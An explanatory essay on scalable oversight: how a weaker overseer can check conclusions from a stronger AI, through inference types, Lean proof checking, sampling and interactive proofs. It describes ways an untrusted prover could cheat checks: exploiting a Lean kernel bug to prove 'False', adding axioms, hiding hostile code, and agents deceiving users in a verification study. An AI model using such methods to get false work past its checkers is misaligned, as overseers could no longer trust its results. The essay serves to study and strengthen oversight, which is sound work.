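# Which kinds of machine reasoning a weaker overseer can check

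## Overseers, checks and six kinds of inference

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system that is more capable than the people or models in charge of it. Part of that problem is judging single conclusions, such as a proof or forecast that the supervisor could not have produced and has limited time to accept or reject. How well the supervisor can do this depends on the kind of reasoning behind the conclusion. An expert's hunch may be as reliable as a page of algebra, but it gives the supervisor no written steps to check.

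Here, the *overseer* is the person or weaker model that must decide whether to accept a conclusion. The *prover* is the stronger, untrusted system that offers the conclusion and some support for it. The word "prover" comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. In that field, an interactive proof is an exchange in which a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a limited verifier that a statement is true. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) applies this idea to a person questioning a language model. The person, as verifier, has a fixed number of rounds, gets tired, and sometimes makes mistakes when checking. A review that reaches no verdict within those rounds ends in rejection.

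A good checking procedure is both sound and complete. *Soundness* means that the overseer rarely accepts a false conclusion, whatever the prover does. *Completeness* means that the overseer usually accepts a true conclusion when the prover has supported it honestly. An overseer can achieve soundness alone by rejecting everything, or completeness alone by accepting everything. Achieving both with limited resources is harder. In the model of Zhang and colleagues, each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass, but it also gives the human another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. Suppose the overseer handles each check correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others, and rejects a claim if any check fails. A true claim with honest support then passes twenty checks with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

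### Finding an answer and checking it

A weaker overseer may be able to check a stronger system because checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. Someone solving a hard sudoku may have to try and erase many digits, but checking the completed grid only requires confirming that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains the digits 1 to 9, and that the grid matches the printed clues.

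Factoring large numbers shows the same gap on a larger scale. The RSA numbers are challenge problems, each the product of two large primes, which serve to gauge the security of a common form of encryption. Stephen Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, reports factoring a 270-digit example with Anthropic's model Claude on 19 September 2026, and prints both factors. The search took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, a GPU-year being a year's work by one graphics processor. To check the result, a reader multiplies two 135-digit numbers, which a computer does in far less than a second. (Multiplication shows that the two numbers are factors. A separate test, also quick, shows that each is prime.)

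Some claims are about as hard to check as they are to work out. A completed sudoku grid shows that the puzzle has a solution, but not that it has only one. To establish that, a checker may have to work through the alternatives much as a solver would. Nor can a checker confirm that a bridge is safe with a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers.

### What an overseer can check

Suppose a model gives a county engineer an argument that a small concrete bridge will carry a 40-tonne lorry. The engineer could check five things.

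The most direct check is to test the conclusion itself. The engineer can put 40 tonnes on the bridge and watch. This settles the matter without the engineer having to read the argument, but the bridge may collapse if the conclusion is false, and many conclusions, such as a forecast for 2040, can't be tested in time to be useful. The engineer can also check the premises, such as the length of the span or the amount of steel in the deck. Skill in logic is little help here, because somebody has to go and measure.

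In a *step check*, the overseer judges whether one stated step follows from what came before it. This often takes little effort, because the overseer needs only a few lines in view at once. In an *omission check*, the overseer looks for anything the argument has left out that would overturn the conclusion, such as the river having washed away the soil under one of the supports. This is more open-ended, because nothing in the text marks where the missing fact belongs.

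Finally, in a *track-record check*, the overseer tests the source on cases with known answers and uses the score to decide how far to trust it on new ones. The engineer might ask the model about 200 bridges that already have load tests on file. This works even if the engineer cannot follow the model's argument, but only if the new bridge resembles the old ones and the model answers test cases and live cases in the same way.

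Zhang and colleagues let the user question a premise, request support for an inference, propose a counterexample, or ask for a test that a computer can run. Requests for clarification may guide later checks but do not count as evidence. Most of these moves concern premises, steps and conclusions. Omissions are harder to find by questioning because the user must first suspect them. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments by Michael and colleagues in which a single adviser argued for an answer to a human judge. Many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

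### The six kinds

Philosophers usually count three major types of inference: deduction, induction and abduction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Abduction* (2011). Heuristic inference and analogy have their own literatures. Intuition is barely an inference in the usual sense, since it has no stated premises, but an overseer will often meet conclusions that rest on intuition alone. The bridge can illustrate all six.

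In a deduction, the truth of the premises guarantees the truth of the conclusion. The model might treat the bridge as a beam resting on a support at each end. A load *P* at the middle of a beam of length *L* then produces a bending moment of *PL*/4 there, and a uniform weight *w* per metre adds *wL*²/8. Say the span is 20 metres and the deck weighs 60 kilonewtons per metre. The lorry weighs about 392 kilonewtons. Treated as a single load at mid-span, it contributes 1,962 kilonewton-metres, which overstates the bending from a lorry with several axles. The deck contributes 3,000, for a total of 4,962. If the bridge can resist 6,500, and if it fails only when bending exceeds its resistance, then it will carry the lorry.

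Induction uses only the frequencies in observed cases to draw conclusions about unobserved ones. In its best-known form, as the philosopher John Norton describes it, we infer that all A's are B from the fact that some A's are B. For example, records show that lorries in the 40-tonne class crossed the bridge 1,200 times over ten years and that it carried every one, so we infer that it will carry the next.

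Heuristic inference applies a rule of thumb that holds in normal cases and allows exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* covers the closest philosophical counterpart, reasoning from "rough-and-ready, exception-permitting generalizations". For example, an engineer may treat a bridge as safe for any load up to half its breaking load. This safety factor of two is meant to cover whatever nobody has calculated. The file gives a breaking load of 100 tonnes, so the limit is 50 tonnes and a 40-tonne load counts as safe.

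Abduction, also called inference to the best explanation, means accepting a hypothesis because it would best explain the evidence. (In an older sense, due to Charles Sanders Peirce, the word concerns how people come up with hypotheses.) Suppose a net of fine cracks covers the deck, and none has widened in ten years. Shrinkage as the concrete first dried explains this better than overloading or rusting steel would. So the deck is probably sound, and a sound deck of this design should carry the lorry.

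An analogical argument uses known similarities between two things to support the conclusion that they are similar in a further way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives this form: *S* is similar to *T* in certain known respects; *S* has some further feature *Q*; therefore *T* also has *Q*, or some feature similar to it. For example, the same contractor built a sister bridge from the same drawings, and that bridge carries 40-tonne lorries daily, so this one will too.

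Intuition here means judgement without stated steps. An inspector with thirty years' experience walks across the bridge, looks underneath and says that it will hold, but cannot say why. The closest description in the oversight literature is in Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update*, which notes that an expert may trust a concept because of experience and a feel for the subject, without any argument from simpler principles. The inspector's verdict may well depend on hundreds of past bridges, but the overseer, unlike the reader of an induction, does not see them.

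Every kind except deduction is *defeasible*, meaning that further information can overturn an inference that was reasonable without it. Logicians call deduction monotonic because adding premises never removes a conclusion. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways in which new information defeats an argument. A rebutting defeater, such as a test last week in which the deck sagged badly under 35 tonnes, gives a reason to believe that the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater gives a reason to doubt that the premises support the conclusion. If the engineer learns that most of the 1,200 lorries were running half empty, the record of safe crossings is little evidence that the bridge can carry a full one, but this discovery gives no reason to think that the bridge is weak.

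New information can also undermine the load calculation, but only by showing that a premise is false. A core sample of poor concrete would show that the figure of 6,500 is wrong, but the inference from that figure would still hold. Likewise, an omission can undermine the calculation only if it results in a false premise, such as the assumption that the bridge can fail only by bending.

### How a conclusion arose and what supports it

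The inspector who reached a verdict by intuition could later work through the load equations and hand over a calculation. The overseer would then have a deduction to check, even though no deduction led to the verdict. Philosophers distinguish the context of discovery, how a thinker arrives at an idea, from the context of justification, how the thinker defends it to others. The terms go back to Hans Reichenbach's *Experience and Prediction* (1938), which illustrated them with the difference between how mathematicians find a theorem and how they present it to the public. Reichenbach wrote that the scientific genius has "never felt bound to the narrow steps and prescribed courses ...".

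An overseer should classify a conclusion by the support the prover offers for it, since that is what the overseer can examine. Zhang and colleagues take the same approach with language models. A model's explanation of its answer may not describe how the model reached that answer, so they ask whether the explanation's content stands up to checking and leave aside the model's internal workings.

A mathematical result of July 2026 shows how separate discovery and justification can be. According to the Jacobian conjecture, a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant is a constant other than zero. A polynomial map turns one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication, and its Jacobian determinant measures how it stretches space near each point. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions that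 he had found with the company's model Claude Fable. *Jacobian Conjecture* (Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, 2026) points out that the model gave no explanation. When Monash Lens published *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* later in the week of the announcement, Alpöge had not made public how he prompted the model.

The check needed none of this. Terence Tao prints the map in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new. With *x*, *y* and *z* for the three inputs, its first coordinate is

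(1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*).

At the point (0, 0, −1/4) this equals −1/4. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* equal −1/2, so the expression is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. The other two coordinates are 0 at both points. The map sends both points to the same place, so it has no inverse. The remaining step is to multiply out the determinant and check that it equals −2. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives a three-line program that does the whole check. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed the result in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof.

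Eric Lu of the company Cognition announced on 3 September 2026 that he had factored another RSA number, RSA-260, but how he did it was in doubt. Hall, in *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, asked whether Lu had really used "good old pencil and paper", while kjfriedo, in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, reported help from graphics processors and AI agents. The blog post *New RSA number factored* gives the number and both factors, so anyone can check the result by multiplying the factors, however they were found.

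Discovery is still relevant to checking. Philosophers disagree about how to distinguish it from justification, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* recounts, and an analogy often both suggests a hypothesis and lends it some support. The way an answer arose also matters a great deal to an overseer who relies on a track record, because past scores are good evidence about a new answer only if much the same process produced the earlier answers and the new one.

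A prover also can't always supply a deduction for what it knows. Barnes and Christiano point out that an honest arguer may have used shortcuts based on instinct, and must then either justify them to the judge or give a longer argument without them. They think the situations in which experts can justifiably be 90% confident far outnumber those in which they could write, in reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could verify step by step.

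### Objections to the division, and a coarser one

Gilbert Harman argued in 1965 that induction is not a separate kind of inference. As Aizawa (2025) summarises the argument in *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation*, someone who has seen many A's, all of them B, may conclude that A's are always B if that explains the observations better than rival claims do. On this view, the 1,200 safe crossings support the next one because the strength of the bridge best explains them. If half-empty lorries explain them equally well, the same 1,200 crossings no longer support the next one. Aizawa also discusses two of Norton's examples, inferring "all men are mortal" from "some men are mortal" and inferring "all men are Greeks" from "some men are Greeks". Both inferences have the same form, but only the one about mortality is good.

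If Harman is right, an overseer checking an induction has to look for rival explanations as well as count cases. The label "induction" would still be useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes induction, which appeals only to frequencies or statistics, from abduction, which appeals to explanation, with or without statistics. This is enough to sort arguments by the support they state, though it doesn't settle why the good ones are good.

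A more practical objection is that real reasoning mixes the kinds. The load calculation is deductive, but its premises may come from other kinds of inference. The resistance of 6,500 may rest on tests of a few concrete samples, which is induction, and on a reading of the crack pattern, which is abduction. The premise that the bridge can fail only by bending may be a rule of thumb for spans of this type. Analogies are mixed too. *Arguments by analogy and what we can learn about them from Aristotle* (2014) reconstructs them as complex arguments with inductive, abductive and deductive components, and argumentation theorists still dispute whether some analogies are deductions. The objection seems correct, so it makes sense to apply the six labels to single steps. A conclusion that depends on one defeasible step is itself defeasible, however many deductive steps surround it.

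Barnes and Christiano's working hypothesis is that there are broadly two ways to know things. One is step-by-step reasoning about implications, which includes logic and computation. The other is learning and generalising from data, which includes pattern matching and Bayesian updating (revising probabilities as evidence arrives). Deduction clearly belongs in the first category, and induction and most intuition belong in the second. Heuristics, abduction and analogy fit partly in both. A prover can write out each of them as a short series of steps, but the reasons for trusting a rule of thumb, or for thinking one explanation more likely than another, usually come from past experience.

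Barnes and Christiano based their dividing line on the method they were testing, debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other before a judge who can verify only what the debaters lay out in steps. For decisions that no sufficiently small or error-tolerant argument can justify, Barnes and Christiano see two options. Researchers could look for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably find the flaws, or find a way to trust the representations and heuristics that a model has learned from its training data.

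## Deduction written as a formal proof

Deduction is the only kind of inference in which a machine can check every step. Whether a deductive step is valid depends only on its form, so a program can test it without any knowledge of the subject. Someone must first write the argument in a formal language, where each symbol has one exact meaning and a fixed list of rules determines which steps are valid. Programs that check such arguments are called proof assistants. The most widely used in mathematics is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura released in 2013, as the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* recounts.

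### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean file contains definitions, theorem statements, and proofs. The file below proves that the square of an odd number is odd, an example de Moura also uses in talks.

```
import Mathlib

def IsOdd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1

theorem odd_square (n : Nat) : IsOdd n → IsOdd (n * n) := by
  intro ⟨k, h⟩
  exact ⟨2 * k * k + 2 * k, by rw [h]; ring⟩
```

The first line loads Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The next defines *n* as odd if *n* = 2*k* + 1 for some natural number *k*. The line beginning "theorem" is the statement, and the last two lines are the proof. The first of them assumes that *n* is odd and gives the name *k* to the number that makes it so. The second offers 2*k*² + 2*k* as the number that makes *n*² odd, with instructions for proving that *n*² = 2(2*k*² + 2*k*) + 1. (If *n* is 7, then *k* is 3, the new number is 24, and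 49 = 2 × 24 + 1.)

The instructions "rw" and "ring" are tactics, which are programs that write proof steps. Here "rw" replaces *n* with 2*k* + 1 and "ring" does the algebra. A part of Lean called the elaborator runs them and builds a proof term, a single long expression that spells out every step. Then the kernel, a much smaller program, checks that each rule fits the expressions it is applied to and that the whole term proves exactly the stated theorem. In Lean a statement is a type and a proof is an object of that type, so this check resembles the one that stops a programmer from adding a number to a word. If a bug in "ring" produced a bad step, the kernel would reject the term.

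Only the kernel needs to be correct. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, describes the elaborator as untrusted by design. Someone with a bad proof could bypass it and write the compiled files directly, so the kernel has to reject bad terms on its own.

Whether the kernel accepts a proof depends only on the statement and the proof term, so persuasive writing makes no difference. If the kernel's rules never lead from truths to a falsehood, and the kernel applies them correctly, a cleverer prover can find more of the valid proofs that exist but cannot get a false statement accepted. If the kernel has a bug, however, some false statements do have proof terms that the kernel accepts, and a cleverer prover is more likely to find one. The Lean reference manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones, meaning code that tries to trick the user or exploit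 bugs, and recommends the strictest checks for them.

An overseer has very little left to do when a formal proof is short. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example from July 2026 in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, a post on his Xena Project blog. A colleague sent him a twelve-page PDF in which OpenAI's model Sol gave a counterexample that answered a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's in algebraic geometry. Buzzard replied that he would not read AI-generated informal mathematics and asked for a Lean version. Four hours later he had a 1,076-line Lean file written by Anthropic's model Fable. He scanned it for anything other than theorems, since a Lean file is also a program and could delete the files on his computer. Then he checked that the statement used only concepts from Mathlib, that it asserted the existence of a counterexample,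 and that the proof compiled. This took him under five minutes and did not require him to follow the argument.

Reading the PDF would have taken Buzzard longer, and he might have learned less from it. In the same post he recalls reading through another AI-written exposition and missing a false claim in it. A company testing its formalisation tool on the document found the error and produced an explicit counterexample.

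### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, whose zeros control the distribution of the prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of it, a Lean library of 17 million lines. A person reading one line a second without a break would need about 197 days to finish it. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof were correct.

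The communities applied four criteria that Buzzard had published nine days earlier in the Xena Project post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The formal statement must be the right one, the code must compile, the theorem in the code must be exactly that statement, and the proof must be valid.

People judged whether the statement was right. Alpöge's theorem uses Mathlib's existing definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. The hypothesis is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. In the code, the excluded even numbers are −2(*n* + 1) for natural numbers *n*. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so the first excluded number is correctly −2. A mathematician can check a definition this short in a few minutes, although it relies on Mathlib's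 definition of the zeta function.

Machines did most of the remaining checking. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 modules (the library's separate files) compiled without errors. Dozens of other people compiled the library and got the same exported proof. A change somewhere in 17 million lines could have given a familiar name a new meaning, so the community wrote a short file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools compared that statement with the theorem that Alpöge's library proves, and both found a match. Sutherland also confirmed that the copy of Mathlib in use was byte-for-byte identical to the official one.

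Another way to cheat is to add an axiom. Anyone can declare one in a Lean file, even the Riemann hypothesis, and the kernel will accept whatever follows from it. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, and this theorem depends on three, all standard. Propositional extensionality treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. The axiom of choice picks an element from any collection known to have one. Quotient soundness lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal, as when clock times twelve hours apart count as the same position of the hour hand.

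Finally, several programs checked the proof term itself. They worked from an export, a 62-gigabyte file of inert data, so that hostile code in the original library could not interfere. Nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey wrote independently in another programming language, accepted the proof in about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. A newer checker, con-leche, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64. Five modules exceeded the default step limit of the checker lean4lean and passed once Sutherland raised it. The versions of con-leche and a sister program bundled with Lean returned no verdict because they did not support one type in the proof. These were failures of completeness, which can delay the checking of a valid proof but don't let a false theorem through.

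People therefore judged the statement, the three axioms and whether the checkers could be trusted, while the checkers verified every inference. One complication is that Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a tool from Anthropic, where Alpöge works. But Sutherland published the logs, the commands and a digital fingerprint of each file, so anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the work. Needing such a computer may be a real barrier for a weak overseer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He told the company that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

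### Getting the statement right

According to its manual, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement somebody intended. Buzzard illustrates this with a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ* for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement should have required *a*, *b* and *c* to be positive.

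That mistake is fairly harmless, since no proof of the false statement will compile. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is worse. The Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* contains a critique of draft definitions in the theory of algebraic groups. One of them defined "unipotent" so that only the identity element qualified, which made every group count as "reductive", a property meant to hold for only some groups. Under that definition, a flawless proof that a particular group is reductive would establish nothing of interest.

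The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because Mathlib already had all the definitions. The Xena Project points out that a recent formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. These include definitions of the sporadic groups, which are the exceptional entries on the list. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

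Buzzard thinks the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is sensible, because if one definition described the wrong group, the right group would be missing from the list, and the claim that the list is complete would be false and so unprovable. But a proof wouldn't reveal a definition loose enough to let in extra groups, since the theorem would still be true and perhaps much easier to prove. Someone still has to read the definitions to check for that.

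A formal theorem can be correctly proved without being the main theorem of the accompanying paper. Of 290 papers that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 came with code that lacks even a statement of the main theorem. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily be misled. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports a website's check of its own 26 Lean files using Buzzard's questions. Six kernels accepted all 26, but thirteen statements on the site claimed more than the files proved.

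### Bugs in the kernel

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an apparent formal disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it only because of a bug. The conjecture says that every starting number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise triple it and add one. For example, starting from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

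De Moura traces the fault to how Lean's kernel handled user-defined types that take parameters. In certain nested definitions, the kernel dropped a parameter without checking it if the parameter did not appear in any of the type's fields. A prover could hide an ill-formed expression in such a parameter and get the kernel to accept a proof of "False", from which any statement follows. Three days after Kumar's release, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short example and reported it, and the developers had a fix within an hour.

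A week-old version of nanoda, a second checker, also accepted the proof. Nanoda did check the expression that the kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug, and the proof exploited both bugs. A developer had reported and fixed the nanoda bug only a week before the Lean report. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he cannot rule out that the model had seen the report. Lean4lean had the same fault as the official kernel because its author had copied that part of the design. A second checker adds much less protection if it shares code with the first, or if a capable prover can search both for weaknesses.

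Lawrence Paulson, who works on a rival proof assistant, took the episode as evidence against the whole practice of independent checking. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that a researcher at OpenAI, using an AI specialised in cybersecurity, had found several more mistakes in the kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This partly answers Paulson by showing that a second checker can block an attack on the first, but people found these bugs by looking for them, not because two checkers had disagreed about somebody's theorem.

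The longer-term response is a checker with its own correctness proof. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) introduced one such checker, con-leche, in October. Claude wrote it and proved it consistent, under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner of the organisation that develops Lean. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning it can be read as a true description of some collection of sets. "False" has no model, so con-leche can never accept a proof of it. This rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz affair, as well as flaws in Lean's underlying logic.

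Relying on con-leche still means trusting the official Lean kernel, which checked its correctness proof, and the consistency of set theory, which the proof assumes. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also have bugs. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. The result, con-ron, is built with a different compiler, which is unlikely to have the same bug.

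An AI wrote the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and an AI also wrote one of the main programs that accepted it. The official kernel and nanoda accepted the proof too, which makes the check less circular, because a scheme to get a false proof past all of them would need a separate flaw in each. Breitner (2026) adds in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without explicit instructions to do so. That is reassuring about current models, but an overseer who wants soundness against any prover can't rely on it.

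### Proofs about software

Engineers can use the same method to prove that a program behaves as intended. Most projects used to be unable to afford this, because it took years of expert work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) puts the length of the proofs at about 180 million lines.

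The properties came from fuzzing tests that developers of these libraries already used. Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see if any of them makes it crash. A Russian report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), describes how the researchers automatically converted these tests into formal specifications. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a crash, whereas fuzzing can only test a sample of those inputs. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in the widely used library libexpat.

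A proof based on a test does not cover library functions that the test never calls. A library can also pass the test without crashing and still return wrong answers.

Even a specification of the right answers can leave out something essential. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes a project in which an AI converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved that, for any data under one gigabyte and any compression level, compressing the data and then decompressing it returns the original. This guarantee is useful, but a program that left the data unchanged in both directions would also satisfy it, because the theorem does not require the compressed file to be smaller. The omission does little harm here, since anyone can see the size of a file. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that now that proofs are becoming easier to produce, the hard part of verification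 is choosing the specification and the model of the program. They write for a company that sells verification services, but the zlib theorem supports their argument.

### Translating what a user wants

A mathematician can often take a formal statement from Mathlib, but a request in ordinary language, such as asking an AI agent to book a holiday, has to be translated first. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model for this. The model breaks the request into simple facts to look up in the record of what the agent did. Ordinary code extracts facts such as prices and dates where it can, and the model answers the remaining questions, such as whether a meal contains an allergen. The model also writes rules in Dafny, a verification language, to combine these facts. Z3, a program that solves logical constraints, then determines whether the facts satisfy the rules.

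In one example, a user asks for a trip to Paris with a budget of $800 and adds that if the agent books a flight, the hotel must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a flight for $450 that lands on 16 March and a hotel for $300 from 15 March. The total of $750 is within budget, but the hotel starts a day early, so Z3 rejects the booking. A language model reading the whole record might have overlooked the mismatch.

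However, the formal rule in this example doesn't quite match what the user asked for, because it allows check-in *on or after* the arrival date. A hotel booking from 19 March would pass, though the traveller would have nowhere to sleep for three nights. Z3 would apply the rule correctly, and the only mistake would be in the translation. Fact extraction has the same weakness, because the solver would accept the model's report that a meal is free of nuts even if it were wrong.

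The experiments suggest that the division of labour helps. Zhou and colleagues tested agents built on seven models and report an average improvement of 16.6% over language models that judge the record directly. A judge with 7 billion parameters detected deception by agents with 72 billion parameters more than 90% of the time. But a majority vote of three leading AI models determined which answers counted as correct, so the scores measure agreement with those models and would not reveal an error that all three tend to make. The experiments are good evidence that a small model with a solver can match the verdicts of larger models at lower cost, and weaker evidence that those verdicts match what users want.

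### What a valid proof leaves open

A person can know that a theorem is true without knowing why. In 2021 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked the Lean community to check a difficult proof of his that he still had some doubts about. According to slides from Lean (2026), Johan Commelin's team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. When the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the Riemann hypothesis, they looked forward to work that would explain the new ideas in the proof. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston, for whom such explanation was the whole point: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves."

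An overseer who only has to accept or reject one theorem doesn't need to understand the proof. An overseer who has to decide what to do with the result, or which theorem to ask for next, does need to understand it. Lean doesn't help with that choice. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, told the Simons Foundation that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, which is correct but uninteresting.

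A proof also can't establish that its premises about the physical world are true. If the load calculation for the bridge came as a Lean file, the kernel could check every step for the county engineer, but someone would still have to test whether the concrete is as strong as the calculation assumes.

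## Long arguments checked by sampling and questioning their steps

Most deductive arguments are written in ordinary language, not as formal proofs, and an overseer may have time to check only a few dozen steps out of a thousand. The overseer can pick those steps at random, check them carefully, and judge the whole argument by the result. Whether this works depends on how many steps must be wrong before the conclusion fails.

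### Robust and fragile arguments

Suppose 5% of the steps in a 1,000-step argument are wrong. The probability that 59 randomly chosen steps are all correct is about 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. An overseer who checks 59 random steps and finds no errors can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of the steps are wrong. The length of the argument makes almost no difference, so 59 checks would give about the same confidence for an argument of a million steps.

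Now suppose only one of the 1,000 steps is wrong. A sample of 59 steps has about a 6% chance of including it. For a 95% chance of catching it, the overseer would have to check 950 steps, which is hardly less work than checking them all.

Spot checks therefore suit a *robust argument*, whose conclusion still holds if a small share of its steps is wrong. For example, inspectors who examine 1,000 bridges and find 900 in good condition can correctly conclude that most are, even if they misjudged 50 of them. Mathematical proofs are usually fragile because later steps build on earlier ones, so a single mistake can undermine the result.

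OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three of them the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a single sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. A reader who sampled a few dozen steps from a long proof would probably miss an error like this.

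Sampling also covers only the steps that the argument states. A proof by cases may handle nine cases correctly and overlook a tenth. The only faulty step is the claim that there are only nine cases, so to catch the error the overseer has to sample that step and think of the missing case.

For some fragile claims, random sampling takes more work than checking everything. Zhang and colleagues consider an AI's claim that a conference schedule is free of conflicts, which breaks down into 100 requirements, such as that no speaker is due in two sessions at once. If the schedule violates one requirement, a random draw picks it with probability 1/100. An organiser who carries out each check correctly 90% of the time, and who wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a bad schedule, needs 332 random checks to pass. Checking every requirement once takes only 100 checks, and would show whether the schedule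 is free of conflicts if the organiser made no mistakes.

### A random check that exposes any error

For some computations, a random check has a good chance of catching even a single error. The standard example is a test that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. Suppose a model claims that two square tables of numbers, the matrices *A* and *B*, multiply to give a third, *C*. The overseer picks a random list *t* of 0s and 1s, works out *Bt*, multiplies it by *A*, and compares the result with *Ct*. The two always agree if *C* is right, and they differ at least half the time if *C* is wrong anywhere.

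For example, let *A* have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the model's answer, *C*, has 51 in place of 50. If *t* is (0, 1), then *Bt* is (6, 8) and *A*(*Bt*) is (22, 50), while *Ct* is (22, 51), so the test exposes the error. If *t* is (1, 0), both sides are (19, 43) and the test misses it. The wrong entry affects the result only when the second number in *t* is 1, which happens half the time. Errors in several entries of the same row can cancel out, but changing one of the matching numbers in *t* from 0 to 1 changes their sum, so they can't cancel for both values.

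Ten runs, each with a new random list, reduce the chance of missing an error to at most 1 in 1,024. With 1,000 rows, each run takes about three million multiplications, while computing the product the textbook way takes a billion.

The test works because each number in *Ct* combines a whole row of *C*, so an error anywhere in the row can change that number. An overseer can't combine the steps of a prose argument this way.

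### Interactive proofs when the computation needs human judgement

Complexity theorists have found similar checks for a wide range of computations. Their best-known result is IP = PSPACE, which Adi Shamir published in 1992. IP is the class of problems whose answers a verifier can check quickly by putting random questions to a prover. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Here "quickly" and "reasonable" mean that the time or memory needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Shamir proved that the two classes are the same. A verifier could, for instance, check a claim that the first player can force a win in a complicated board game, even if working through all the lines of play would take longer than the age of the universe.

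The proof expresses the computation as low-degree polynomials. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points, so a prover who gives a false one will almost certainly fail a check at a random point. As in Freivalds' test, a small error in the original computation can be detected at nearly every point.

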